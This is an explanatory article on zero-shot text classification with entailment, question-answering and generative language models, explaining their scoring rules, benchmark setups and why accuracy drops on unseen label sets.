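# Zero-shot text classification with question-answering, entailment and word-sense models, and why accuracy falls on unseen label sets

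## Classifying text without training examples for the categories

Text classification assigns a text to one or more categories, such as "sport" or "business" for a news report, or "positive" or "negative" for a review. People usually build a classifier by labelling many texts by hand and training a model on them. Zero-shot text classification skips the labelling. Someone names the categories, and a model trained for another purpose scores how well each name fits the text.

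Zero-shot text classification often uses a model trained to answer questions about a passage, judge whether one sentence follows from another, or pick the dictionary sense of a word in its context. Such a model can sort text into categories once each category is written as a question, a statement or a definition. Researchers ran many of the central experiments between 2019 and 2022, on models that are small by the standards of 2026. They repeatedly found that models that did well on the task they were trained for, or on categories they had examples of, did much worse when the categories were new.

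### Labels as numbers, labels as words

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's language model of the same name, which is trained in two stages. Pre-training needs no labels. The researchers took 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces, blanked out most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting parameters, adds a small output layer, and adjusts the whole model on labelled examples of one task, such as news reports marked "sport" or "business". Pre-training takes much more computation than fine-tuning, which takes an hour or so on a single specialised chip.

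The trouble with new categories sits in that output layer. BERT condenses the report into a vector *C* of *H* numbers (768 in the smaller version). The output layer is a table of weights with *K* rows, one for each label, and *H* columns. The score of label *k* is the product of its row with the vector, *w<sub>k</sub>* · *C*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

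*p<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*w<sub>k</sub>* · *C*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*w<sub>j</sub>* · *C*)

For the agency, *K* is 2. Row 1 stands for sport and row 2 for business, but the calculation doesn't use the words "sport" and "business". The engineers could rename the categories "A" and "B" and every number would stay the same. In *A weakly supervised textual entailment approach to zero-shot text classification* (2023), Pàmies, Llop and colleagues call such labels "meaningless indices".

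Suppose a new report reads "A tremor shut the port and left 4,000 homes without power." The editors want to file it under "natural disaster", but the classifier has no row for that category. Its two existing probabilities must add up to one, so it files the report under sport or business, probably business because the report mentions a port. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) gives the real example of news about COVID-19, which no classifier trained before December 2019 had a category for. The engineers can add a third row, but without labelled reports of natural disasters, they can't train its 768 weights.

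The engineers can solve this by moving the label from the output to the input. BERT accepts two texts in a single sequence, with a separator between them, and its attention mechanism runs across both, so the representation of each word draws on all the other words. The engineers can therefore feed in the report together with the words "natural disaster" and train the output layer to predict whether the two belong together. A model used in this way is called a cross-encoder. Its output layer still has two rows, but they now mean "fits" and "does not fit", whatever the label. To classify a report, the engineers run the model once with each label and choose the label with the highest "fits" score, so they can add a category by typing a few words.

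It also takes computing time, because every label needs its own pass through the model. Pàmies and colleagues left out datasets with more than 500 labels for this reason. The design makes an answer possible but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The score for "natural disaster" can only be as good as what the model learned from its source task about how wordings relate to passages. That task uses other pairs of texts, such as questions with passages or, for an entailment model, premises with hypotheses.

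### Dataless classification

The idea of using the label's words is older than BERT. *Importance of Semantic Representation* (Chang, Ratinov and colleagues, 2008) introduced it as "dataless classification", using Wikipedia instead of a language model. The method treated each Wikipedia article as a concept. For each word in a text, the program looked up the articles containing it, then combined them into one vector of weighted concepts. It did the same for the name of each category and chose the category whose vector was closest to the text's. A post about abortion law and the label "American politics" may share no words but still have similar vectors, because the same articles mention both.

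The method averaged 85.29% accuracy on ten two-way choices between internet newsgroups, such as baseball against politics, and 88.62% on twenty between sections of the Yahoo! Answers website. Guessing would give 50%. Matching on shared words alone gave 65.73% and 66.79%, so most of the gain over guessing came from the Wikipedia concepts. An ordinary classifier trained on ten labelled examples scored lower than the dataless method on both collections, but with a hundred examples it scored higher, at 92.41% and 94.37%.

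To get the newsgroup result, Chang and colleagues rewrote the newsgroup names by hand because many of the originals were not real words. For example, they changed "comp.sys.mac.hardware" to "computer systems mac macintosh apple hardware".

They also argued that a rough name can be enough. Their argument assumes that each category has an ideal point, and that every document is closer to its own category's ideal point than to any other by at least γ. If the vector of each category's name is at most η from the ideal point, using names instead of ideal points changes the comparison between two categories by at most 2η, so the right label is still chosen as long as η is less than γ/2. Names can therefore be less precise when categories are far apart than when they are close together. Chang and colleagues single out Christianity against religion in general as the hard pair. When they trained a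 classifier on labelled posts from these two groups, the words it relied on most included "nntp", "rutgers" and "thanks", which reflect who happened to post where and could not be guessed from the names. General knowledge about label names cannot recover category boundaries that depend on details unrelated to the names' meanings.

Song and Roth (2014), in *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification*, extended the approach to choices among many categories. Like Chang and colleagues before them, they also used bootstrapping, in which the classifier trains on its own confident decisions about unlabelled texts. The bootstrapped version was competitive with classifiers trained on thousands of labelled texts.

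### Two ways of withholding labels

Early studies differed on how new a category had to be for a test to count as zero-shot. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, proposed two fixed setups that later work adopted.

In the *label-partially-unseen* setup, the model gets labelled examples for some of the labels and must then choose among all of them. Yin and colleagues split ten Yahoo! Answers topics into two groups of five and made a training set for each group, with 130,000 labelled texts per topic. One group includes "Health" and "Computers & Internet", and the other includes "Sports" and "Politics & Government". Every topic is therefore seen in one run and unseen in the other, which guards against skewed results if one group is easier. *Flexible Job Classification with Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) calls this setup generalised zero-shot learning.

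Keeping the seen labels on the list at test time makes the task harder, because a model fine-tuned on five topics may well be biased towards those five whenever they are available. In an earlier study of customers' intents, which Yin and colleagues criticise, the model could choose only from the new intents.

In the *label-fully-unseen* setup, the model gets no labelled data for the task. The test texts and ten topics are the same, but the model relies entirely on other resources, such as Wikipedia or an entailment model that scores statements like "this text is about sports". Yin and colleagues applied both setups to two further datasets. One covers nine emotions, and the other, an early test on event types, covers eleven kinds of emergency, such as "water supply" or "evacuation". A text in the emergency dataset may have several labels. Both datasets also contain a none class for texts that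 no other label fits.

Current usage follows the stricter setup. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of 22 English datasets, counts a result as zero-shot if no labelled examples from its tasks were used to train or choose the model. Aarab cautions that developers often document only part of their models' pre-training text, which may include public test datasets. This problem hardly arose in 2008. "Unseen" therefore means only that nobody knowingly trained the model on those labels.

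### Texts, label set and task

Accuracy can drop between training and use because the texts, the label set or the task has changed. The texts change when a news agency trains a classifier to sort its own reports into sport and business, then runs it on social-media posts with the same labels. The label set changes when the agency still classifies its own reports but its editors add "natural disaster". The task changes when a model that learned to judge entailment or answer questions has to sort news.

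The standard vocabulary separates these only in part. Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, define a *domain* as the space of possible inputs and their distribution, *P(X)*, and a *task* as the set of labels and the rule that connects inputs to labels, *P(Y|X)*. Document collections on different subjects are therefore different domains, while sorting documents into two classes is a different task from sorting them into ten. By this definition, a new label set changes the task, not the domain. Changing the question being asked also changes the task, but either change can happen without the other. Going from five topics to ten adds possible answers but keeps the question of what the text is about. Going from sentiment to toxicity changes the question, so the same sentence can be negative for sentiment and positive for toxicity.

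Papers use the terms "domain" and "label shift" loosely. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) and note that "domain" has no precise definition. They use "label shift" to mean that the same input now has a different correct label, or that the labels themselves are new. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) uses it to mean that some labels have become more or less common, and classes it as a type of "domain shift". *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) refers to a "domain difference" between a source task and a target task.

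This looseness makes results harder to interpret. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-shot Event Extraction via Transfer Learning*, used models trained on general question-answering and entailment data to find events in text and assign them to 33 types. The results fell far short of supervised systems, which the paper attributes to a failure of "transferring to a different domain". But the texts, the event types and the task of finding events were all new to the models, so the gap alone doesn't show which of these caused the poor results. Pan, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Task Transfer and Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Question Answering*, are more careful, treating the change of task and the change of texts as separate problems with separate remedies.

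Measuring the effect of one change requires keeping the other two fixed. Chang and colleagues changed only the source of the texts and kept the labels "baseball" and "hockey". A word-counting classifier tested on newsgroup posts was right 97% of the time when trained on newsgroup posts, but 60% when trained on Yahoo! Answers. On Yahoo! Answers, its accuracy fell from 93% to 89% when it was trained on newsgroup posts instead. The dataless method, which uses no training texts, scored between 94% and 96% on both collections. Changing the texts can therefore reduce accuracy greatly or only slightly, even when the labels stay the same.

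The label-partially-unseen setup isolates the effect of changing the label set, since the seen and unseen topics come from one website and the question is the same for both. The label-fully-unseen setup is more realistic but less informative. When the model comes from a source task, this setup doesn't separate the effects of new texts, new labels and a new task. For example, an entailment model applied to Yahoo! topics is tested on all three changes at once.

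A new label set is still a shift for a model that reads the label as part of its input. Hupkes and colleagues describe how wording a task as a natural-language question converts a shift in the labels into another kind of shift, which a model can handle without further training. For the agency's cross-encoder, "natural disaster" is now an unfamiliar input rather than a missing row in the output layer, and models can fail on unfamiliar inputs too.

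### Reading the scores

Accuracy, the share of texts that get the right label, is the simplest measure and can hide exactly the failure at issue. Say the agency tests its new three-way classifier on 100 reports, with these invented results:

| True category | Reports | Filed as sport | Filed as business | Filed as natural disaster | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 70 | 63 | 7 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
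| Business | 20 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Natural disaster | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Accuracy is 79%, but the classifier does poorly on natural disaster reports. *Precision* is the share of reports filed under a label that belong there. The classifier filed four reports under natural disaster and two were right, so precision is 0.50. *Recall* is the share of reports belonging under a label that the classifier filed there. It found two of the ten natural disaster reports, so recall is 0.20. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either one is low. For natural disaster it is 0.29.

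*Macro F1* is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.60. The new category has the same weight as sport, so the failure on it clearly lowers the average. *Weighted F1*, which Yin and colleagues report for emotions and emergencies, weights each label's F1 score by its number of texts. In the example it is 0.78, which again mostly hides the failure. Aarab uses macro F1 as the main measure because it treats every class alike and his datasets range from two labels to 77.

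These scores should be compared with a baseline. A program that filed every report under sport would reach 70% accuracy on the agency's test, though its macro F1 would be 0.27. When the labels are equally common, the baseline depends only on how many there are, so always giving the same answer scores 50% with two labels and 10% on the ten Yahoo! topics. Yin and colleagues' version of the dataless method scored 28.6% on those ten topics. That is far below the 88.62% from 2008, but the earlier figure came from choices between two categories at a time.

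## Entailment models as classifiers

Yin and colleagues proposed classifying text with entailment models and used the dataless method as a baseline. They argue that people who categorize a news report silently ask themselves whether "this text is about sport" is true, given the report. An entailment model performs the same kind of task by scoring whether a premise implies a hypothesis.

An entailment model is trained on pairs of sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The premise "The airline's profits doubled last year" entails "The airline made a profit" and contradicts "The airline made a loss". It is neutral towards "The airline hired more pilots", which could be true or false given the premise. A model fine-tuned on thousands of these pairs has not been trained to classify news reports. Yin and colleagues proposed writing the classification task as more pairs of the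 same form, so that the model needs neither a new output layer nor labelled reports.

### From a label to a score

The agency's report, "A tremor shut the port and left 4,000 homes without power", becomes the premise, and a template turns each label into a hypothesis. The template "This text is about ..." produces "This text is about sport", "This text is about business" and "This text is about natural disaster". The template also determines what the model checks for. Yin and colleagues used "this text expresses ..." for emotions and "the people there need ..." for emergencies, so the same model can check a text for anger and then for a need for shelter.

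The model reads the premise together with one hypothesis at a time. For text *x* and label *y*, a model with three outcomes produces three raw scores: *e*(*x*, *y*) for entailment, *u*(*x*, *y*) for neutral and *c*(*x*, *y*) for contradiction. Softmax turns them into probabilities, and the probability of entailment is

*p*(*x*, *y*) = exp(*e*) / (exp(*e*) + exp(*u*) + exp(*c*))

Yin and colleagues cut the three outcomes to two. Before training, they merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment". The reason lies in what a classifier has to decide. The tremor report leaves open whether "This text is about business" is true and comes close to ruling out "This text is about sport", but the agency does the same thing with a label in either case, which is to leave it off. With a single score *n* for non-entailment, the formula becomes

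*p*(*x*, *y*) = exp(*e*) / (exp(*e*) + exp(*n*))

Merging "neutral" with "contradiction" also has a practical reason. Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Political DEBATE*, trained entailment models on political texts that other researchers had labelled for many purposes. Those labels record only whether a category applies. They don't distinguish a text that contradicts "This text is about a terrorist attack" from one that doesn't address it, so only a two-outcome scheme fitted all the data. The merger seems to do little harm. Aarab trained models both ways and found almost no difference overall, though the three-outcome version did somewhat worse on topics.

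Entailment training matters more than the sentence-pair format, at least in a test by Sainz and Rigau (2021) in *Ask2Transformers*. They assigned subject areas such as medicine or music to 1,540 definitions from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English. A model fine-tuned on the entailment dataset MultiNLI (MNLI) ranked the right area first for 78% of the definitions. BERT without entailment training scored the same pairs of definition and subject area using its pre-training skill of judging whether one passage follows another. It was right for 2% of the definitions, about the same as guessing.

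### Choosing one label, several or none

If every text must get exactly one label from the label set *L*, the usual rule takes the label with the highest entailment score:

*ŷ* = argmax<sub>*y* ∈ *L*</sub> *e*(*x*, *y*)

Some classifiers rank by the probability *p* instead, as *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) describes. The two orders can differ, because *p* also depends on the other scores for the pair. Many programs also convert the entailment scores into shares that add up to one across the labels:

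*q*(*x*, *y*) = exp(*e*(*x*, *y*)) / Σ<sub>*y′* ∈ *L*</sub> exp(*e*(*x*, *y′*))

When a text may have several labels or none, each label needs a decision of its own. The classifier compares *p* with a threshold *τ<sub>y</sub>*, which can differ from label to label, and keeps every label that reaches it:

*L̂*(*x*) = { *y* ∈ *L* : *p*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *τ<sub>y</sub>* }

If no label reaches its threshold, the set is empty and the answer is the none class.

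The next table applies both rules to the tremor report and to a second report, "The museum will open late on Thursdays from next month", which fits none of the agency's three labels. All the scores are invented.

| Report | Label | Entailment score *e* | Non-entailment score *n* | Probability *p* | Share *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremor | Sport | −4.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tremor | Business | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
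| Tremor | Natural disaster | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Museum | Sport | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Museum | Business | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Museum | Natural disaster | −3.0 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The best-scoring label for the tremor report is natural disaster, with a share of 0.82. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to each label separately also assigns business, which is defensible for a story about a closed port. The business share of 0.18 doesn't reflect this second fit because the two labels' shares must add up to 1.

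The museum report shows the opposite error. Business has the largest share, 0.67, although the model gives only a 12% probability that the report is about business. Shares depend only on the differences between the labels' scores, so adding 3 to all three entailment scores would leave every share unchanged but raise the probability for business from 12% to 73%. Choosing the label with the largest share therefore always assigns a label, however badly all the labels fit. With a threshold of 0.5 on each label's probability, the museum report correctly gets no label.

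The company Hugging Face's widely used program for zero-shot classification divides a total score of 1 among the labels unless the user asks for separate scores. In a discussion on the company's website, *Different results than Inference API*, a user complained that the program gave "art" a share of 0.64 for the sentence "i like eating cheese" when the only labels were "art" and "war". With two labels, a lead of less than 0.6 in the raw score is enough to produce that share. The person who replied advised scoring the labels separately.

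If each label is scored separately, someone has to set the thresholds. In another thread, *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a user reports many scores above 0.9 for a list of custom tags. A reply recommends trying examples until a threshold works, and choosing a single label where possible, because finding the best of several labels is easier than judging each one alone. Trying examples means checking them by hand, which is a little of the labelling that the method was supposed to avoid.

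Part of the trouble may be that the program computes separate scores by comparing entailment with contradiction and dropping the neutral score. Suppose a model gives the museum report and "This text is about business" the invented scores 0 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −3 for contradiction. The probability of neutral is then 0.98 and that of entailment 0.02. Without the neutral score, the probability of entailment rises to 0.95. Merging neutral and contradiction into one class before training avoids this, because neutral pairs then count against the label.

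Sainz and Rigau tried discarding every answer with a share below 5%, which raised precision from 81.6% to 83.2% and lowered recall from 81.6% to 81.0%. The gain was small, and the museum report would easily have passed this threshold.

### The test with no labels seen

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT separately on three entailment datasets, MNLI, RTE and FEVER. MNLI labels each sentence pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. RTE comes from a series of competitions in recognising textual entailment. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset whose premises are pieces of evidence and whose hypotheses are claims. A fourth classifier, the ensemble, sums the three models' probabilities.

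They applied these models to the ten topics, nine emotions and eleven kinds of emergency without training them on any of the labels. The topic test has 100,000 texts, 10,000 for each topic. The emotion test has 16,000, mostly tweets, with some fairy tales, descriptions of events and artificial sentences. In 2,000 of them no emotion applies. The emergency texts, which Yin and colleagues call "situations", come from a dataset of 5,956 that its makers designed for settings where nobody has labelled data. Each label supplied two hypotheses, one with its name and one with its WordNet definition, and the label counted as positive if the model accepted either. (Definitions alone usually did worse than names.)

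The baselines need no labelled texts from the three tasks either. One always gives the most common label, and another is the dataless method. A third uses Word2Vec to represent each word as a vector, adds up the vectors for the text and for each label separately, and chooses the label closest to the text. The last is a BERT classifier that Yin and colleagues trained on 100,000 Wikipedia articles to tell an article's real categories from three random ones. Like the entailment models, it is a cross-encoder, but it was trained on a different source task.

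| Method | Topic (accuracy, %) | Emotion (weighted F1, %) | Situation (weighted F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Word2Vec | 35.7 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Dataless method | 28.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| Wikipedia categories | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.7 |
| Entailment, MNLI | 37.9 | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Entailment, FEVER | 40.1 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Entailment, RTE | 43.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| Entailment, ensemble | 45.7 | 25.2 | 38.0 |

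All the entailment models beat guessing on all three tasks, but none does well. Even the ensemble assigns the wrong topic to more than half of the texts.

The models rank differently on topics, emotions and situations. The model trained on RTE is the best single entailment model for topics and situations but the worst for emotions, where it scores about half as much as the FEVER model. The MNLI model scores reasonably well on emotions, but on situations it does no better than adding up word vectors and scores well below the dataless method, which uses no neural network. The Wikipedia classifier scores higher than every entailment model on topics but almost ten points lower than the RTE model on situations.

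Small differences in the table mean little, because Yin and colleagues give a single score for each model, and Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) found in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* that entailment classifiers are unstable. But the RTE model scores 22 points higher than the MNLI model on situations and 10 points lower on emotions. Reversals that large are hard to explain by a general skill of judging entailment that carries over to any label set, because the model with the most skill should score highest on every set.

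Yin and colleagues try to explain the results by how closely the training data resembles the test data. The Wikipedia classifier does best on Yahoo! questions, and sorting those by topic is much like sorting Wikipedia articles by category. They also suggest, without testing it, that the situation pairs may be closer to RTE than to MNLI. That explanation would also have to account for another reversal, in which MNLI became the best starting point once the models had labelled examples for some of the labels.

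Emotion labels pose a different problem, because a text can suggest an emotion without implying it. One test text reads "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", and the correct label is "fear". Yin and colleagues note that finding this label takes common-sense inference, not word matching. But the sentence doesn't strictly entail fear, since the writer might have been annoyed, or used to it. The annotators chose the most plausible emotion, whereas entailment training teaches a model to accept only what follows from the premise. Similarly, a report of an earthquake makes "the people there need shelter" likely without stating it.

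On the situation test, the ensemble recognised water, shelter and food well but did poorly on evacuation, infrastructure and regime change. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the difficult labels being abstract and the easy ones being common words that also occur more often in the data. Frequency can't fully explain the gap, because the test set has 271 texts about infrastructure and 289 about water. The difference between those two labels probably comes from the words themselves, since a text about a water shortage is likely to contain "water", while one about a collapsed bridge has little reason to contain "infrastructure".

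If the agency chose its model by the topic scores, it would choose RTE, which is the weakest of the three on emotions. To find out which model suits a new label set, it would need texts labelled with that set, and it has none. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend an ensemble. It scores only 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than the best single model, but it avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one, which on situations would lower the score by more than 20 points.

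### Universal classifiers

If resemblance to the training data matters so much, one remedy is to train on pairs that look like classification. Any labelled dataset can supply them. A text with its correct label in the template makes an entailment pair, and the same text with a wrong label makes a non-entailment pair.

In *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*, Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a stronger successor to BERT, on five entailment datasets and 28 classification datasets, with 389 classes in all. The result is still a two-outcome entailment model that chooses the label with the highest entailment score. They call it universal because the same weights work for any classification task that people can phrase as hypotheses.

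To measure the effect on new tasks, they left one dataset out of the training mix, tested the model on it, and repeated this for the others. The mix raised performance on the left-out dataset by 9.4% on average, compared with training only on the five entailment datasets. They also describe negative transfer, in which training on some tasks lowers the score on another.

A left-out dataset does not always have a new label set, though. Five of the 28 datasets contain reviews labelled positive or negative (two of films, and one each of Amazon products, apps and local businesses). Another five concern toxic comments on Wikipedia. When the IMDb film reviews are left out, the model can still learn "positive" and "negative" from the other four review datasets. The 9.4% therefore includes gains on familiar labels in new texts as well as gains on unseen labels.

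The next version, from April 2024, gives a cleaner comparison because Laurer tested it without training on any of the 28 datasets. Some of its models learned from two entailment datasets and several hundred thousand artificial texts. Laurer used one language model to help draw up more than 500 classification tasks for 25 professions, and another to write the texts. Hugging Face's *bge-m3-zeroshot-v2.0* page lists the scores as macro F1, so they can't be compared with the 2023 results, which use a different measure. The best of these models averaged 0.676 over the 28 datasets, while BART trained on MNLI alone, an older and very popular entailment classifier, averaged 0.497.

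The new training data accounts for only part of that lead, because the two models also use different underlying networks. Trained on the same artificial data, the large version of RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, scored 0.622. Replacing RoBERTa with DeBERTa therefore raised the score by about 0.05 on its own.

The gains are also uneven. On Amazon reviews, the score rose only from 0.937 with the older classifier to 0.952 with the best new model. On the ten Yahoo! topics, it rose from 0.299 to 0.621. On 56 categories of statements in party manifestos, it rose from 0.084 to 0.258, which is still poor. A related model scored 0.673 without examples from the 28 datasets and 0.846 after training on up to 500 texts per class, so a model with mixed training still scores well below one that has seen the labels.

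Burnham and colleagues further trained the general-purpose 2023 models on 201,691 political documents with 852 hypotheses, 36 of them about events. They took more care than most to keep the test hypotheses new. They drew some hypotheses at random and removed every document with those hypotheses from the training data, along with all paraphrases of them. The resulting models outperformed the original ones. On hypotheses about events, they performed about as well as two much larger language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

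In this test the hypotheses were new, but the documents often came from collections used to train the model. The benefit of that training is clearest in a dataset of tweets that quote other tweets, where the model has to work out which of two people holds an opinion. Burnham and colleagues measured success with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The large general-purpose model scored below zero and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.29. Their own large model scored 0.88, which they attribute to explicit training on such documents. Training on the same kind of text and question evidently helps a great deal when only the label is new. That is the case for an agency that adds "natural disaster" to its list of news topics, but not for one that switches from news topics to customer complaints, where the text and the question change too.

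Burnham and colleagues describe a limit of entailment models that more training doesn't remove. A hypothesis should be short and answerable with a simple yes or no, and many categories are hard to express that way. If "natural disaster" should include floods, exclude droughts, and count only events with casualties, a large generative model can take those conditions in its instructions, but an entailment model needs them all in one sentence.

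### One pass per label

The procedure is also slow for long label sets. Yin and colleagues' topic test needs two million passes for each entailment model, because each of the 100,000 texts is paired with two hypotheses for each of ten labels. Sainz and Rigau reduced the computation for a fixed label set by using their best classifier to label about 79,000 dictionary definitions, then training a model a fifth of its size on the results. The smaller model scores all the labels in a single pass. It ran 425 times as fast, and F1 fell only from 92.1% to 91.4%. But like the agency's original classifier, it can't assign a label outside the set it was trained on.

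Newer designs try to keep the open label set without the repeated passes. In *GLiClass*, Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues (2025) feed the text and all the labels into the network together, so one pass scores the whole list. They report efficiency comparable to that of embedding models, which turn texts and labels into vectors separately. *SCX Router* (2026) adapts this design to choose which AI model should handle a user's request. It feeds the text and then the labels into Qwen3, a language model that reads from left to right, and passes the output to GLiClass's scorer. Because the labels come last, the program can store its work on the text and reuse it. A small additional network lets the labels interact in both directions before scoring.

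Development of entailment cross-encoders has slowed. Laurer's *Zeroshot Classifiers* still lists the DeBERTa model from 2024 as the most accurate in the series. A later version, *ModernBERT-large-zeroshot-v2.0*, runs much faster and accepts longer texts but is slightly less accurate. In Aarab's 2026 benchmark, entailment cross-encoders have plateaued and other kinds of model have overtaken them.

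## Question-answering models as classifiers, and their test on event extraction

A label can be written as a question instead of a statement. The agency can ask a question-answering model "Is this text about a natural disaster?" rather than score "This text is about natural disaster", and use the answer to classify the text. Some of these models answer yes or no, some copy their answer from the passage, and some choose from a list of options.

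### Yes or no

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collected yes/no questions that people typed into Google, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?", and paired each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. The training set has about 9,400 questions, and the answer to 62% of them is yes. A cross-encoder fine-tuned on these pairs gives a probability of "yes". To classify a report, the agency asks one question per label and compares the probabilities, or applies a threshold to each, as with entailment scores.

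Answering yes/no questions and judging entailment are closely related. Clark and colleagues got their best result by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI's entailment pairs and then on BoolQ's yes/no questions. That model answered 80.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for people. Training first on entailment data helped more than training first on paraphrases or on questions whose answers are copied from a text.

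However, MNLI contains neutral pairs and BoolQ has no equivalent. Annotators kept a BoolQ question only if they found a passage that answered it, so the model always had grounds for a yes or a no. A "no" usually rested on something in the passage. For example, a passage about a series filmed in Toronto implies that the series was not filmed in the White House. Only 6.6% of the BoolQ questions that Clark and colleagues analysed required a conclusion from what the passage left out. A classifier, by contrast, should answer "no" to most labels because the text has nothing to do with them.

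Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022), in *Yes, No or IDK*, added the missing "I don't know" (IDK) cases by pairing BoolQ questions with wrong passages that shared as many nouns and verbs with the question as possible. They then trained the larger version of BERT to answer yes, no or IDK. Accuracy fell from 72.9% with two answers to 33.6% with three.

The training may have failed. A third of the BoolQ test questions had no answer, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would have scored about the same as this one, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored about 41%. On a second test, which Sulem and colleagues built from event data, 52% of the questions were unanswerable and the model scored 52.0%. Training the model on MNLI beforehand raised its BoolQ score to 42.7%, barely better than always answering "yes".

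### Answers copied from the passage

A span model answers with a stretch of the passage. Its output layer gives every word one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the vector that BERT computes for word *i*, and *w<sub>s</sub>* and *w<sub>e</sub>* are two learned vectors, then

*P*<sub>start</sub>(*i*) = exp(*w<sub>s</sub>* · *a<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*w<sub>s</sub>* · *a<sub>k</sub>*)

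*P*<sub>end</sub>(*j*) = exp(*w<sub>e</sub>* · *a<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*w<sub>e</sub>* · *a<sub>k</sub>*)

Du and Cardie (2020), in *Event Extraction by Answering (Almost) Natural Questions*, score a candidate answer running from word *i* to word *j* by adding *P*<sub>start</sub>(*i*) and *P*<sub>end</sub>(*j*). A marker at the beginning of the input stands for "no answer". They discard the candidate if word *i* is less likely than the marker to be the start, or if word *j* is less likely than the marker to be the end.

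A span model labels parts of a text instead of the whole. A question replaces each label, so "Who buys something?" finds the words to label "buyer", and adding a label means writing another question. An answer of "no answer" corresponds to the none class. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) traces early work on the "no answer" option to a 2017 project by Levy and others, who wanted to use question answering to extract relations that had no training examples.

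One of the two relevant datasets for training span models is SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) present in *Know What You Don't Know*. It has about 130,000 training questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third of the questions can't be answered from their paragraph. The writers of these unanswerable questions had to make them relevant to the paragraph and make sure it contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the tempting answer is the name of the act.

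Michael, Stanovsky and colleagues (2017) built the other dataset, QAMR, in *Crowdsourcing Question-Answer Meaning Representations*. They paid people to write as many questions as they could about a single sentence. A sentence about Pierre Vinken joining a board produced questions such as "What will he join?" and "What day will Vinken join the board?" The rules required the answer to be obvious and explicit in the sentence, so QAMR has no unanswerable questions.

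### Multiple choice

Puri and Catanzaro (2019), in *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models*, gave GPT-2 a single question, such as "Which of these choices best describes the text?", followed by all the labels and the text. GPT-2 is a language model that writes text one piece at a time, and it answered by writing out its choice.

The model was trained on web pages linked on Reddit. Each page came with 2 to 15 Reddit post titles, and the model had to pick the one that belonged to the page. Half the time, "none of the above" replaced one of the titles, sometimes the correct one. Because titles vary so much, every example works like a small classification task with new labels. Training the model to predict which Reddit forum a page came from did not transfer to new tasks at all.

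The largest model, with 355 million parameters, averaged 62.9% accuracy on six datasets. Guessing averaged 33.1%, and a model of the same size fine-tuned on labelled examples averaged 91.9%. The zero-shot model scored 80.2% on Amazon reviews, which have two labels, but 49.5% on the ten Yahoo! topics and 44.8% on DBpedia's 14 categories of encyclopedia entry. Puri and Catanzaro suggest that it can rule out unlikely labels but struggles to choose between the two most plausible ones. A model trained on a quarter of the pages was more accurate on the three topic datasets and less accurate on the three sentiment datasets.

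Multiple choice avoids running the model once per label, but a model that writes its answer can write something that isn't on the list. On the Yahoo! topics, for example, GPT-2 could merge "Education & Reference" and "Science & Mathematics" into "Education & Mathematics". Such answers made up less than 1% of answers in the main tests. Those tests left out "none of the above", so they don't show whether the model could use that option on real label sets.

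### Meta-tuning

In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a yes/no model on classification itself, whereas the models described so far learned from titles or from questions that were not written for classification. They gathered 43 labelled datasets and wrote 441 questions for the 204 labels, such as "Does the tweet contain irony?" and "Is this text expressing a need for evacuation?". They then fine-tuned a model to answer these questions, a method they call meta-tuning. The universal entailment classifiers of 2023 use the same idea with hypotheses instead of questions.

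Zhong and colleagues tagged each dataset with properties such as "emotion" or "social media" and grouped datasets that had the same tags. To make sure a test dataset was unseen, they removed its whole group from training. A model tested on film reviews therefore could not have learned "positive" and "negative" from hotel reviews. The left-out tests of the universal classifiers allowed this kind of overlap.

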